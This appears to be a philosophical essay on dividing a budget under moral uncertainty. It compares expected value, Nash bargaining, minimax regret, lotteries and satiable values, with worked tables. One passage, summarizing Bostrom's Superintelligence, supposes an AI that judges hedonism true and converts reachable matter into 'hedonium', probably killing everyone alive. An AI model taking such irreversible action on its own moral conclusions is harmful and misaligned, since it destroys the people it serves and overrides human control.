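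Charles Manski's *Diversified Treatment under Ambiguity* (2009) develops this rule for uncertainty about facts. A planner must assign each member of a large group of similar people to one of two treatments, without knowing which is better and with no basis for assigning probabilities. Suppose a new treatment could save up to 30 more lives per thousand patients than the old one, or up to 10 fewer. If a fraction f of the patients get the new treatment, the largest regret is 30(1 − f) if it turns out better and 10f if it turns out worse. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at f = 0.75, so the planner should give the new treatment to three quarters of the patients, even though total benefit is linear in the number treated.

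In Manski's problem, a mixed assignment limits the damage from a wrong choice and also lets the planner compare the treatments before treating the next group. An agent that funds projects A and B gets only the first benefit, since seeing what each project achieves usually doesn't reveal which achievement is valuable. The agent in the two-project budget also has credences, and it would be odd to ignore the difference between a credence of 0.99 and one of 0.01. The rule is more appealing to someone who has a list of value hypotheses but can't say how probable any of them is.

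The following table compares the rules. The disagreement utilities for the Nash rule are 0, and both hypotheses are linear.

| Rule | Credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Credences 0.9 and 0.1 | Credences 0.6 and 0.4, B's utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize V | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Nash bargaining | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 | 60 / 40 |
| Proportional split | 60 / 40 | 90 / 10 | 60 / 40 |
| Minimax regret | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 33 / 67 |

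Minimax regret uses the scale but ignores the credences, and the Nash rule does the reverse. An agent could use both by multiplying each regret by its hypothesis's credence before minimizing the largest. With two linear hypotheses on the same scale, this gives the proportional split again, because the weighted regrets, 0.6(1 − s) and 0.4s, are equal at s = 0.6.

Regret also depends on options the agent would never choose. Suppose a new project, which the agent must fund entirely or not at all, is worth 2 on hypothesis A and −5 on hypothesis B. Its largest regret is 6, so the agent rejects it. But the project raises the best attainable utility on hypothesis A to 2, so giving project A a share s of the budget now has a regret of 2 − s on hypothesis A and s on hypothesis B. The agent minimizes the larger regret by giving everything to project A, whereas it would have split the budget evenly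 without the new project.

### Breaking the independence axiom

All these rules conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose a fair coin determines who controls the budget. On heads, a colleague gives all 100 units to project A, and on tails, the agent divides them. The agent can't affect what happens on heads, so by independence it should rank its plans for tails just as it would rank the same divisions after seeing tails. The Nash products, with disagreement utilities of 0, reverse the ranking:

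| Units for A / B on tails | Nash product before the toss | Nash product after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 / 80 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 60 / 40 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to give project A only 20 units on tails, because A will get everything on heads. After tails, the agent would rather give A 60 units, so it abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing about which hypothesis is right.

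A minimax-regret agent plans an even split before the toss and still prefers one after tails, because what happens on heads causes no avoidable regret. But it violates independence in another way, by ranking a coin flip between giving everything to project A and giving everything to project B above either option. Each option has a maximum regret of 1, while the flip has an expected regret of only 0.5 under each hypothesis.

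Proportional owners also keep the same shares before and after the toss. At equal credences, however, nothing favors one corner choice over the other. Independence then implies that a coin flip between them is no better than either. Under both linear hypotheses, the even split is as good as the flip. Anyone who strictly prefers the even split must therefore reject independence or hold that one option can be better than another even when the two are equally good under every hypothesis.

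Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't treat the violation of independence as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximizing expected value must violate one of the axioms. Lloyd argues that the axioms for factual uncertainty needn't apply to moral uncertainty, partly because the errors of a moral theory, unlike bad luck at dice, don't average out over time. People can also be morally unsure how cautious to be about factual risks. If moral uncertainty had to follow the same rules, they would also be unsure how to handle their moral uncertainty, then how to handle that further uncertainty, and so on without end.

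The best reply combines these points with the lack of a common scale. An agent that accepts independence and the Pareto condition must use fixed weights, and with linear hypotheses those weights determine where the whole budget goes. If no fact settles the weights, the agent may reasonably prefer a rule that doesn't need them, even if the rule sometimes makes it change its plans. But this reply doesn't apply when the hypotheses clearly share a scale, as they might if they differ only about how many people a policy will affect in morally relevant ways. A missing scale also doesn't require a split, since splitting the budget and spending it all on one option may both be permissible.

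### Whether the hypotheses were linear

The case for these rules depends heavily on the judgment that, in certain examples, a donor should split the money even though both theories are linear. People may find linearity hard to imagine because nearly all real causes have diminishing returns at some scale. Someone who pictures deworming programs and soup kitchens may be picturing programs that eventually run out of people to help. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that in such cases either the theories are not really linear or a split is not really better, whatever people first think.

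To test for concavity, one can ask the donor to assume that one theory is certainly true, and then whether she would prefer 50 units for its project to a coin flip between 100 units and none. If she would, the theory as she understands it is concave, and maximizing V may already recommend a split. If she is indifferent but still wants to divide the money when she is unsure between theories, curvature can't explain her choice.

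The wish to split may also be a habit. Lloyd cites evidence that investors often divide their savings evenly among the funds a provider offers. Many put four fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, but four fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed. Lloyd admits this looks irrational, but says his intuition about dividing donations between moral theories survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments.

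Small donations to large causes are the defenders' best examples, because diminishing returns hardly ever justify splitting them. Plant thinks most people who spread their giving across worldviews are responding to moral uncertainty, not to diminishing returns within one view. If that is true of small donors who understand how little difference their gifts make, they are rejecting the weighted sum. But if they would give everything to one cause once they understood this, they had misjudged how quickly returns diminish under their hypotheses and don't need a new rule.

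## Flipping a coin or dividing the budget

Someone who wants both causes to count could also toss a coin to decide which one gets all the money. Under the Nash rule with linear hypotheses, a suitably weighted toss is exactly as good as a split, though most people probably don't think of the two as equally good.

An agent that maximizes V never needs a coin. Suppose a lottery selects option x₁ with probability r₁, x₂ with probability r₂, and so on up to xₘ. Under hypothesis i, the lottery's expected utility is

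r₁uᵢ(x₁) + … + rₘuᵢ(xₘ)

The agent multiplies this by the credence pᵢ and adds up the results for all the hypotheses. If we collect the terms for each option instead of each hypothesis, the sum becomes

V(lottery) = r₁V(x₁) + … + rₘV(xₘ)

The lottery's value is the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the value of the best prize. It equals that value only if every option the lottery might select is tied for best. In the two-project budget, a lottery that gives everything to project A with probability 0.6, and otherwise to project B, has a V of 0.52, while giving A everything for certain has a V of 0.6.

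The proof holds for utility functions of any shape. But a split isn't one of the prizes in a lottery between the two corner choices, so the proof doesn't establish whether the split or the lottery is better. That depends on the shape of the utility functions, as the following table shows for equal credences.

| Utility of x units | V of an even split | V of a fair coin flip | V of either corner choice |
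|---|---|---|---|
| √(x/100) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x/100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (x/100)² | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 under all three functions, because it gives each project either 0 or 100 units and the functions agree at those two points. With convex utilities, an agent that insists on giving both hypotheses some influence should use a lottery to choose which project gets the whole budget, rather than split the money. The same is true if each project needs at least 70 units to achieve anything. A 60/40 split then achieves nothing, while a 60/40 lottery has an expected utility of 0.6 on hypothesis A and 0.4 on hypothesis B.

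*Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) makes a related point about distributing goods among people. If the goods are divisible and everyone's utility is concave, lotteries don't make any new combinations of expected utilities possible.

### When a rule favors the lottery

The Nash rule maximizes the expected logarithm of each hypothesis's expected gain, so it can rank a lottery above every one of its possible outcomes. Suppose the agent has one indivisible grant. Giving it to project A is worth 1 on hypothesis A, giving it to project B is worth 1 on hypothesis B, and both disagreement utilities are 0. If project A gets the grant with probability r, the expected utilities are r and 1 − r, and the agent maximizes r^0.6 × (1 − r)^0.4. This is the formula for the divided budget with a probability in place of a share, so the best r is 0.6.

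Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove this for any two theories that disagree about two options, as long as the disagreement point gives each theory its worst result. Other disagreement points change the odds, and some lead the agent to choose one option outright.

If the budget is divisible and utility is linear in money under both hypotheses, a 60/40 split and a 60/40 lottery each have an expected utility of 0.6 under one hypothesis and 0.4 under the other, so the rule ranks them equally. Splitting half the money 60/40 and allocating the rest by a 60/40 lottery ranks the same.

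At equal credences, the Nash products for the split and the coin flip equal the values of V in the table, so the two rules agree on whether to split or flip for all three shapes. They disagree about the corner choices, which have a V of 0.5 but a Nash product of 0.

### Wanting to split but not to flip

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use this indifference as an objection to the Nash rule. They don't think people who want to split a donation between poverty and animal welfare, as James does, would generally be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. If they are right, the Nash rule recommends the split James wants without capturing his reason for wanting it.

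One could reply that James should ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If 10,000 donors with equal budgets each toss their own 60/40 coin, project A has about a 95% chance of getting between 59% and 61% of the money. Someone who cares about how society divides its resources could then be indifferent between splitting and tossing. The reply is weaker for small groups. With ten donors, project A has a one-in-three chance of getting either at most 40% or at least 80% of the money.

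Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this reply in a footnote and answer that it uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. They prefer to settle what a single agent should do before asking which procedures work well for many. The earlier example of a hundred small donors supports them. Under square-root hypotheses, if each donor tosses a 69/31 coin, the expected value is about 0.720, compared with 0.721 for an exact split. But the benefit of splitting the money comes from diminishing returns, and donors who maximize V have just as much reason to want it. If returns are linear, the donors have nothing to coordinate.

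James may also dislike the coin for reasons unrelated to how much good it does. A charity can plan more easily around a promised 40 units than around a 40% chance of 100, and a donor may find a coin toss embarrassing to explain. His reluctance would then be weak evidence about how he values the results.

But suppose James sets such reasons aside and still strictly prefers the even split when both theories are linear and equally probable. He would presumably still prefer it if the bank charged a fee of one unit for making two payments. Each project would then get 49.5 units, so the split would be worse than the coin toss on both theories, with a utility of 0.495 rather than an expected utility of 0.5.

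### Two orders of averaging

James could defend his preference by pointing out that the coin always leaves one cause with nothing. He would then be judging the final results, whereas the Nash rule uses each hypothesis's expected utility. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains artificial agents to pursue several rewards at once, face the same choice. The agent's return is a list of totals, one for each reward, and a designer uses a function f to turn the list into a single score. If the totals are uncertain, the designer can average each total and apply f to the averages, which gives the *scalarized expected returns*. Or the designer can apply f to each possible list and average the scores, which gives the *expected scalarized returns*.

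If f is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, which is why the proof above could collect the terms by option. The order can make a large difference for other functions. Suppose an agent has two turns and can earn 1 unit of one of two rewards on each turn, and f multiplies the two totals. The agent can also follow a policy that always earns 0.9 of each reward.

| Policy | Possible totals | f of the expected returns | Expected value of f |
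|---|---|---|---|
| One turn on each reward | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| A coin toss decides where to spend both turns | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| The duller policy | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

A designer who averages the returns first ranks taking turns and tossing a coin equally, as the Nash rule does. A designer who averages the scores prefers dividing, as James does, but also ranks the duller policy above the coin toss, even though the coin toss earns more of both rewards on average.

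Which order is right depends on what the totals represent. If they are amounts of friendship and fun, and utility is their product under a single hypothesis, then averaging the scores gives the expected utility. So the duller policy is better than a coin toss between a world with no fun and a world with no friendship. But if the totals are utilities under rival hypotheses, the coin toss is better than the duller policy whichever hypothesis is right. In that case, an agent that averages the scores makes the same mistake as choosing Middle by the square-root rule.

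Repetition makes the choice of order less important. If the agent repeats the two turns many times and tosses a new coin each time, its average totals will almost certainly be close to (1, 1). A designer who applies f to those long-run averages will value tossing coins and taking turns almost equally. This doesn't help an agent that divides one budget once, because it has no long-run average.

### One kidney and two patients

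The best-known argument for valuing a lottery more than its prizes is based on fairness between people. Diamond (1967) raised it in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's theorem. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* presents the example with one kidney and two patients, each of whom has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a total utility of 1. A fair coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, which also totals 1, so a society that adds up utilities is indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a patient. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both patients a chance.

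Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish between judging individual preferences *ex ante*, before an uncertainty is resolved, and *ex post*, afterward. The coin toss treats the patients equally ex ante, but it makes no difference ex post, since one patient has the kidney and the other doesn't, just as if an official had picked. As with the square-root rules for Alpha and Beta, taking the root of each patient's *expected* utility ranks the coin toss above choosing a patient, while taking the roots of the *final* utilities ranks the two options equally. Diamond's view therefore requires averaging each patient's utility before taking the root, as the Nash rule does.

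Epstein and Segal develop this view into a full theory. They keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for individuals but drop independence for society, and put two other conditions in its place:

- If society is indifferent between two options, and some people prefer one while others prefer the other, a fair coin toss between them is strictly better than either.
- If society is indifferent between two options, a lottery between them with odds of 1/3 and 2/3 is as good as one with the odds reversed.

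These assumptions, together with continuity and a strong Pareto condition, imply that society ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One such function is the product of the two patients' expected utilities. Choosing a patient outright scores 0, a fair coin toss scores 0.25, and a lottery with odds of 1/3 and 2/3 scores 0.22.

With equal credences and disagreement utilities of 0, the Nash rule ranks options as this product does. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the rule breaks the second condition. Both corner choices have a Nash product of 0, but a lottery giving project A a 2/3 chance scores 0.51, and one giving it a 1/3 chance scores 0.44. Breaking the condition seems right for hypotheses, which need not have equal credence in the way that two patients have equal claims.

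### Harsanyi's reply and the second toss

Harsanyi answered Diamond in 1975. Epstein and Segal report that he denied that lotteries make a decision fairer. He added that even if they did, an official lottery would be superfluous, because people's genes and life histories already result from what he called the "great biological lottery produced by nature". He gave the example of a policy that uses genetic engineering to reassign everyone's genes at random. Few people would think this fairer than leaving everyone's genes alone.

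Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but draw a different conclusion. A lottery is fair before anyone has been assigned genes, and the natural assignment of genes is such a lottery. Afterward, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so a second lottery is unnecessary and may make things worse. Epstein and Segal also repeat Amartya Sen's point that a society that adds up utilities must be indifferent to the random reassignment.

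The coin toss has a similar problem of repetition. Suppose the first patient wins the kidney. If tossing a coin was better than giving that patient the kidney, it seems better to toss again now. The same argument applies after every toss, so nobody ever gets the kidney. Epstein and Segal reply that society should take into account that the second patient has already had a chance.

They show how this works with two people, one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to either person, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. Society maximizes the product of their expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7 and the product is 49. But if the first person wins and society then recalculates, keeping to the plan gives utilities of 12 and 2, with a product of 24. Moving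 all the money to the loser gives 10 and 3, with a product of 30, so society breaks its promise and leaves the winner with no money.

To prevent this, society can average each person's utility with the utility they would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. Keeping to the plan then yields 7 and 7, for a product of 49 again, while giving the loser all the money yields 6 and 7.5, for a product of 45. The same method would stop the Nash agent in the earlier example from abandoning its plan to give project A only 20 units on tails.

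An agent that doesn't keep track of past chances has a reason to split its budget instead of flipping a coin. Suppose it runs a 60/40 lottery and project A wins the whole budget. When the agent reconsiders, giving everything to project A has a Nash product of 0 and running another lottery has one of 0.51, so it keeps choosing another lottery and never spends the money. A 60/40 split is still the best division when the agent reconsiders it. This is a better reply to Greaves and Cotton-Barratt than the appeal to many donors, because it applies to a single agent and to linear hypotheses. It probably doesn't explain James's feelings, though, since most people could trust themselves to honor one coin toss.

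### Whether a hypothesis can deserve a chance

Both of Diamond's claimants are real people, and the one who loses goes without a kidney. A value hypothesis is not a person, so it cannot benefit from a chance of winning.

The people and animals that the projects would help can have claims, but how strong those claims are may depend on which hypothesis is true. If animal suffering counts for little, a 40% chance of spending James's whole donation on animals is mostly a risk of wasting it. He could insist that the animals deserve an equal chance anyway only if he had already settled part of the question he is unsure about.

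A theory can also assign value to fair chances in themselves. It might assign more value to the first patient getting the kidney after a fair toss than to her getting it because an official chose her. That preference belongs in the theory's utility function, just as a concern for equality does, so an agent that maximizes V will toss the coin if the theories it finds credible assign enough value to fairness.

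Lotteries have other uses that might apply better to uncertainty about value. Epstein and Segal describe the case of Holmes, a seaman who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge at his trial held that the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly because no other method could guard against partiality. People can be partial toward hypotheses too. Someone who enjoys meat may talk himself into a credence of 0.51, instead of 0.49, that eating it is harmless. If he follows the more probable of two linear hypotheses with equal stakes, this self-deception reverses his choice, but under a lottery weighted by credence it changes the probability that he eats meat by only two percentage points. If the choice is divisible, splitting it in proportion to his credences protects him equally well.

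### How often people choose to flip

Economists have tested whether people ever want to leave a choice to chance. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked subjects to choose between gambles with known odds, and paid them for one randomly selected round. Some questions appeared three times, far apart and without warning. Others appeared three times in a row, and the experimenters told subjects about the repetition in advance. Because only one round counts, someone who picks one gamble twice and the other once in effect chooses a lottery with odds of 2/3 and 1/3.

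When the repetitions were far apart, 90% of subjects gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the repetitions came in a row, which makes forgetfulness or changing tastes less likely explanations, 71% still did. In some questions, subjects could pay a small fee to let a simulated coin decide, and 29% did this at least once. Nearly all the randomizing occurred in questions where neither gamble was clearly better. In a questionnaire afterward, most of those who had varied their answers to consecutive repetitions said they had done so deliberately, typically mentioning hedging or diversification. In a separate test with stakes ten times as high, half the subjects still varied their answers.

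One explanation Agranov and Ortoleva consider is a model of hedging between utility functions. The agent has a set of candidate functions and, for each one, works out the sure amount of money that would be as good as a given gamble. It then judges the gamble by the lowest of these amounts. If one gamble is good on the first function and bad on the second, and another is the reverse, a lottery between them may be tolerable on both.

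In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), Agranov and Ortoleva survey other studies, some of which involve a conflict between values. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher let subjects keep €7.50, take €5 and give another person €5, or toss a coin to decide. About a third chose the coin. When the choice was between money and a mug for themselves, only 6% chose the coin. In a similar experiment by Miao and Zhong, about half preferred some mixture of two allocations. In a field experiment by Zhang and Zhong, potential donors gave 20% more when they could toss a coin to decide which charity got the money. This is some evidence against the assumption that donors find a coin toss unappealing.

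People also randomize in more important decisions. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, studied applications to German universities. Applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, and only one, selected at random, would count. About 14% submitted contradictory rankings even when they had no strategic reason to.

An agent that maximizes expected utility would be willing to randomize only between options it values equally. But in the experiment for *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2023), most people randomized in most of the questions. Each question paired a gamble with one of a series of alternatives, and people could choose either option or randomize between them. According to the survey, when the gamble was an even chance of $20 or nothing, subjects on average wanted to randomize between it and every sure amount from $5.30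 to $12.

These results don't establish why people randomize. Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures* separated three explanations and found that variability in people's choices accounted for most of the mixing, while a preference for mixtures or an inability to compare the options accounted for only a small part. Agranov and Ortoleva's survey mentions early results in which the same people who liked to randomize over gains disliked it over losses. Even strong evidence that people like to randomize wouldn't show that they value a coin toss as highly as a split. The survey describes no experiment that offered donors a choice between dividing a sum and tossing a weighted coin for all of it, which is the comparison Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's objection depends on.

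## Values satisfied by little sharing a budget with values that always want more

Tossing a coin for the whole budget is especially wasteful when one of the rival values needs very little of it. A value is *satiable* if a small part of the budget nearly fulfills it, and *insatiable* if it keeps gaining from more. In a rich world, the wish that every child have enough to eat is satiable, while total utilitarianism, on which each further happy life is as good as the last, is insatiable. Whether a value is satiable depends on the size of the budget as well as on the utility function.

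### A small share that is nearly enough

Suppose hypothesis A is linear, with a credence of 0.6, and hypothesis B is satiable, with a credence of 0.4. If project B gets x of the 100 units, its utility on hypothesis B is 1 − e^(−x), so a single unit, 1% of the budget, already brings it 63% of the way to its ceiling. The expected value across hypotheses is

V(x) = 0.6(1 − x/100) + 0.4(1 − e^(−x))

One more unit for project B always costs 0.006 and gains about 0.4e^(−x). These are equal when x = ln(0.4/0.006), or about 4.2.

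| Choice | Utility on A | Utility on B | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 95.8 units to A, 4.2 to B | 0.958 | 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Proportional split, 60/40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 60/40 lottery for the whole budget | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Everything to B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Utility is more than 95% of its maximum under both hypotheses. The proportional split does much worse because it spends another 36 units on project B, which raise utility by less than 0.02 under hypothesis B and lower it by 0.36 under hypothesis A.

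Project B gets part of the budget whenever the credence q in the satiable hypothesis is above 1/101, or about 1%, because the first unit for project B adds q in expected value and forgoes only (1 − q)/100.

| Credence in B | Units for project B | Utility on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.91 |
| 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.009 | 0 | 0 |

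If every unit of utility under hypothesis A counted ten times as much, the cut-off would rise to about 9%.

The Nash rule, with disagreement utilities of 0, also gives project B about 4.2 units at credences of 0.6 and 0.4. The rule has no cut-off, so even a credence of 0.001 in the satiable hypothesis gives project B about a tenth of a unit. People who disagree about whether to maximize V may therefore still agree on how to split the budget, at least when the satiable hypothesis is reasonably probable.

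### One galaxy out of a hundred billion

Nick Bostrom has used this asymmetry several times in writing about the far future. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on an AI that discovers that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality. The AI might turn all the matter it can reach into "hedonium", which produces pleasure as efficiently as possible, probably killing everyone now alive. Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and converting the rest. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, so the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms".

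Bostrom supposes in this passage that the morality is true, so he isn't hedging. He admits that anyone who prefers the preserve doesn't always put morality first, but he thinks such a person can still give it great weight. Haggstrom disagrees, because the choice affects only the Milky Way, which makes the other galaxies irrelevant. The preserve might hold 10^24 flourishing beings where there could have been 10^45 happier ones. Pointing to the other galaxies may be no better than excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. Haggstrom still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

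The same disagreement arises for an agent that is actually uncertain, and depends on how the agent scales the hypotheses. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in hedonistic utilitarianism and 0.4 in a view on which a flourishing Milky Way is nearly all that matters. If utility runs from 0 to 1 on each hypothesis, the preserve subtracts 0.6 × 10^(−11) of expected value on the first hypothesis and adds almost 0.4 on the second, so Bostrom's fractions are persuasive. If the agent instead counts each being as one unit on both hypotheses, the preserve subtracts 0.6 × 10^45 and adds only 0.4 × 10^24, so Häggström's objection is correct.

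*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) turns the idea into a policy recommendation and uses the term "resource-satiable values". A very rich society should give such a value the small share it needs if the value has a little support and no direct opposition, and competes with stronger values only for resources. Bostrom and colleagues call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. Uncertainty about values is one of their three reasons for it. The others are that many people now alive would prefer such a future, and that people have reason to be generous.

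One example is a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and slightly about animals. In a poor economy, the planner allows factory farming. As the economy grows, the planner eventually discourages it, and in a rich enough economy it may not matter how much the planner cares about animals, as long as the planner cares at all.

This works because consumers' preferences also have diminishing returns. If their utility is logarithmic in wealth, a planner who cares a tenth as much about animals acts when the economy is ten times as large. Growth does not help in the same way when the rival utility function is linear. If the model's budget rises from 100 units to 10,000 and each unit keeps its value on the linear hypothesis, Project B still gets 4.2 units and the cut-off is still a credence of about 1%. The cut-off falls to 0.01% only if the agent rescales the linear hypothesis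 so that the whole larger budget is again worth 1.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, put numbers on a compromise. They consider artificial minds that could get far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than humans can, and compare three policies:

- Humans get everything.
- The digital minds get everything.
- The digital minds get 99.99%, and humans get 0.01%.

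A total utilitarian would think the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest it might be at least 90% as good as the first from an ordinary human point of view, because the economy would be so much larger than today's. If human utility has the same exponential form as in the model and reaches exactly 90% under the third policy, the best share for humans at credences of 0.6 and 0.4 is about 0.04%. This is four times the share they get under the third policy, and the utilitarian would think it almost as good.

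Shulman and Bostrom think such an arrangement is harder to sustain than to describe. Digital minds that can easily copy themselves could make "effectively insatiable" claims to welfare payments and outvote humans. A compromise that everyone found attractive beforehand might then look like an unjust privilege. One remedy they discuss is to ensure that most of the digital minds created want to uphold the arrangement, though they ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent.

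### Nearby and distant resources

The model treats all units of the budget as interchangeable. Cleo Nardo's *Stratified Utopia* (2025) adds that different values may require different kinds of resources. "Mundane" values, such as raising children or partying on the weekend, concern the region around Earth and require only human-scale quantities. "Exotic" values, such as maximizing total well-being, are satisfied in proportion to the resources devoted to them, wherever those are. Nardo therefore imagines the cosmos as a set of shells. The innermost resembles our world without extreme poverty or factory farms. The shells farther out contain people with mechanical bodies, then simulated worlds, and finally matter arranged to satisfy the most abstract values.

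A bargaining example in the essay shows why this might appeal to both sides. The mundane side values all the nearby resources at 100 and all the distant ones at 1, and the exotic side values them the other way round. If they divide each kind equally, both have a utility of 50.5, but if each takes the kind it prefers, both have 100.

Both functions in this example are linear, so neither side is satiable, and the gain comes entirely from the difference in what they want. An agent that was unsure which side was right, put both on this scale, and maximized V would choose the same division unless its credence in one side was above 100/101, or about 99%. Satiability is a separate reason for compromise and would apply even if both sides wanted the same resources.

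Nardo thinks that this future is desirable but unlikely. The forecast rests on four premises:

| Premise | Nardo's probability |
|---|---|
| Each kind of resource goes to the values that care about it most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence at the time of the division | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Nardo calls the multiplication naive, and in a reply to a reader gives a range of 5–10%. The result could be too low if the premises tend to be true together. For example, a society that can make binding agreements is more likely both to divide resources efficiently and to keep to the division. On the other hand, the reader complained that the essay starts from an attractive future and looks for arguments that it will happen, a criticism Nardo accepted as fair. The reader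 also expected a war over resources to end with one winner taking everything.

### Whether mundane values stay satisfied

Nardo's evidence that mundane values are satiable is mainly introspective. When Nardo imagines that the universe is ten times larger than expected, the part of Nardo that enjoys weekends is indifferent. But Nardo admits that people may think differently about distant galaxies once they face a real decision about them.

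People who reflect for a long time, or become very rich, may also want more. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, says that selfish preferences can be linear. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want to own galaxies as collector's items. As people grow richer, they spend more of each extra unit of wealth on the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, and these need not be altruistic. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

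Even a small linear component in the satiable hypothesis's utility can eliminate the compromise, mainly when that hypothesis is the more probable one. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 in a mundane hypothesis and 0.1 in an exotic, linear one. If the mundane hypothesis is satiable, as in the model, the exotic one gets about 93% of the budget. If an eighth of the mundane hypothesis's utility is linear instead, the exotic one gets nothing, because each unit always adds more expected utility when spent on the mundane hypothesis. When the credences are 0.4 and 0.6, making half of the mundane utility linear only reduces the mundane hypothesis's share from 4.2% to 3.9%.

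A modest value can also require a large share of resources if it includes wanting something to last. Nardo considers giving mundane values all the resources for the first million years and exotic values all of them afterward, but rejects this because people's descendants would eventually lose their world. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a civilization with a tiny share of the reachable universe, which contains about 4 billion galaxies, will eventually have to shrink or end as its resources run down. A larger share would let it go on for longer, so a small one does not satisfy people who care about how long it lasts.

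Status raises a different problem, because it depends on having more than other people. If nearby resources are fixed, someone who wants to outrank a neighbor may seek distant ones. Nardo replies that people today show off with expensive things, not with the greatest possible mass of things, and nearby resources would be the expensive ones. Nardo adds that rivals would have a reason to agree not to compete, since competing uses up resources without changing anyone's rank. The first reply seems stronger, because such an agreement needs nearly everyone to join, and Nardo accepts that an uncoordinated market might not produce one.

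Some people object to certain things wherever they happen, so distance doesn't help. The reader who doubted the forecast imagined one person who thinks wild nature is full of terrible suffering and another who thinks life in an AI-managed environment would be torture. Nardo answers that people with the first view usually care about suffering on any scale, so they would care far more about distant resources than about Earth. That would resolve the competition for Earth, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who is horrified that distant galaxies contain hedonium at all. Suppose that in the two-project budget, any spending on project A reduces utility on hypothesis B to 0. The division that gave project B 4.2 units is then worth 0.575, less than the 0.6 from giving everything to project A, so the agent is back at a corner choice. Bostrom and colleagues avoid this case by requiring that there be no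 direct opposition.

### Trade and threats between value systems

If different *people* hold the values, they can reach a compromise by trading. In an example from Forethought's essay, a majority with common-sense values turns the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, and a utilitarian minority gets all the other galaxies. Both sides could have a future close to the best possible by their own standards, even if one started with much less power. Trade can also produce goods that serve two views at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree on a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

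A compromise between two linear views usually produces much smaller gains, because the most efficient use of a galaxy on one view is unlikely to be worth much on the other. Similar views can be particularly hard to reconcile. In one of the essay's examples, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different deities. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than with the other.

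The timing of the bargain matters too. People who want a few ordinary comforts and, much less urgently, as many galaxies as possible would settle for the comforts if they bargained today. Once they were rich enough to have the comforts anyway, they would bargain for galaxies.

Uncertainty about the size of the universe creates another opportunity for trade. In 2014, the computer engineer Wei Dai imagined that a person's competing values have delegates who can exchange influence in one possible universe for influence in another. Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain 100 or 10,000 units of resources, and a linear delegate and a satiable one each control half of the resources in either case. The satiable delegate gets utility 1 − e^(−y/50) from y units, and offers 100 of its units in the large universe for the linear delegate's 50 units in the small one.

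| | Small universe | Large universe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear delegate's units, before | 50 | 5,000 | 2,525 |
| Linear delegate's units, after | 0 | 5,100 | 2,550 |
| Satiable delegate's utility, before | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Satiable delegate's utility, after | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Both delegates gain on average, so both should accept the deal. But if the universe turns out to be small, the satiable delegate controls everything, and the person should stop acting on the linear value. Dai asked whether people who have already learned that their universe is limited should behave as though their values had made such a deal. An agent that maximizes V does not face this question, because it keeps each hypothesis's weight the same in every universe and so has no influence to trade.

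Threats can undo the benefits of trade. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who do.

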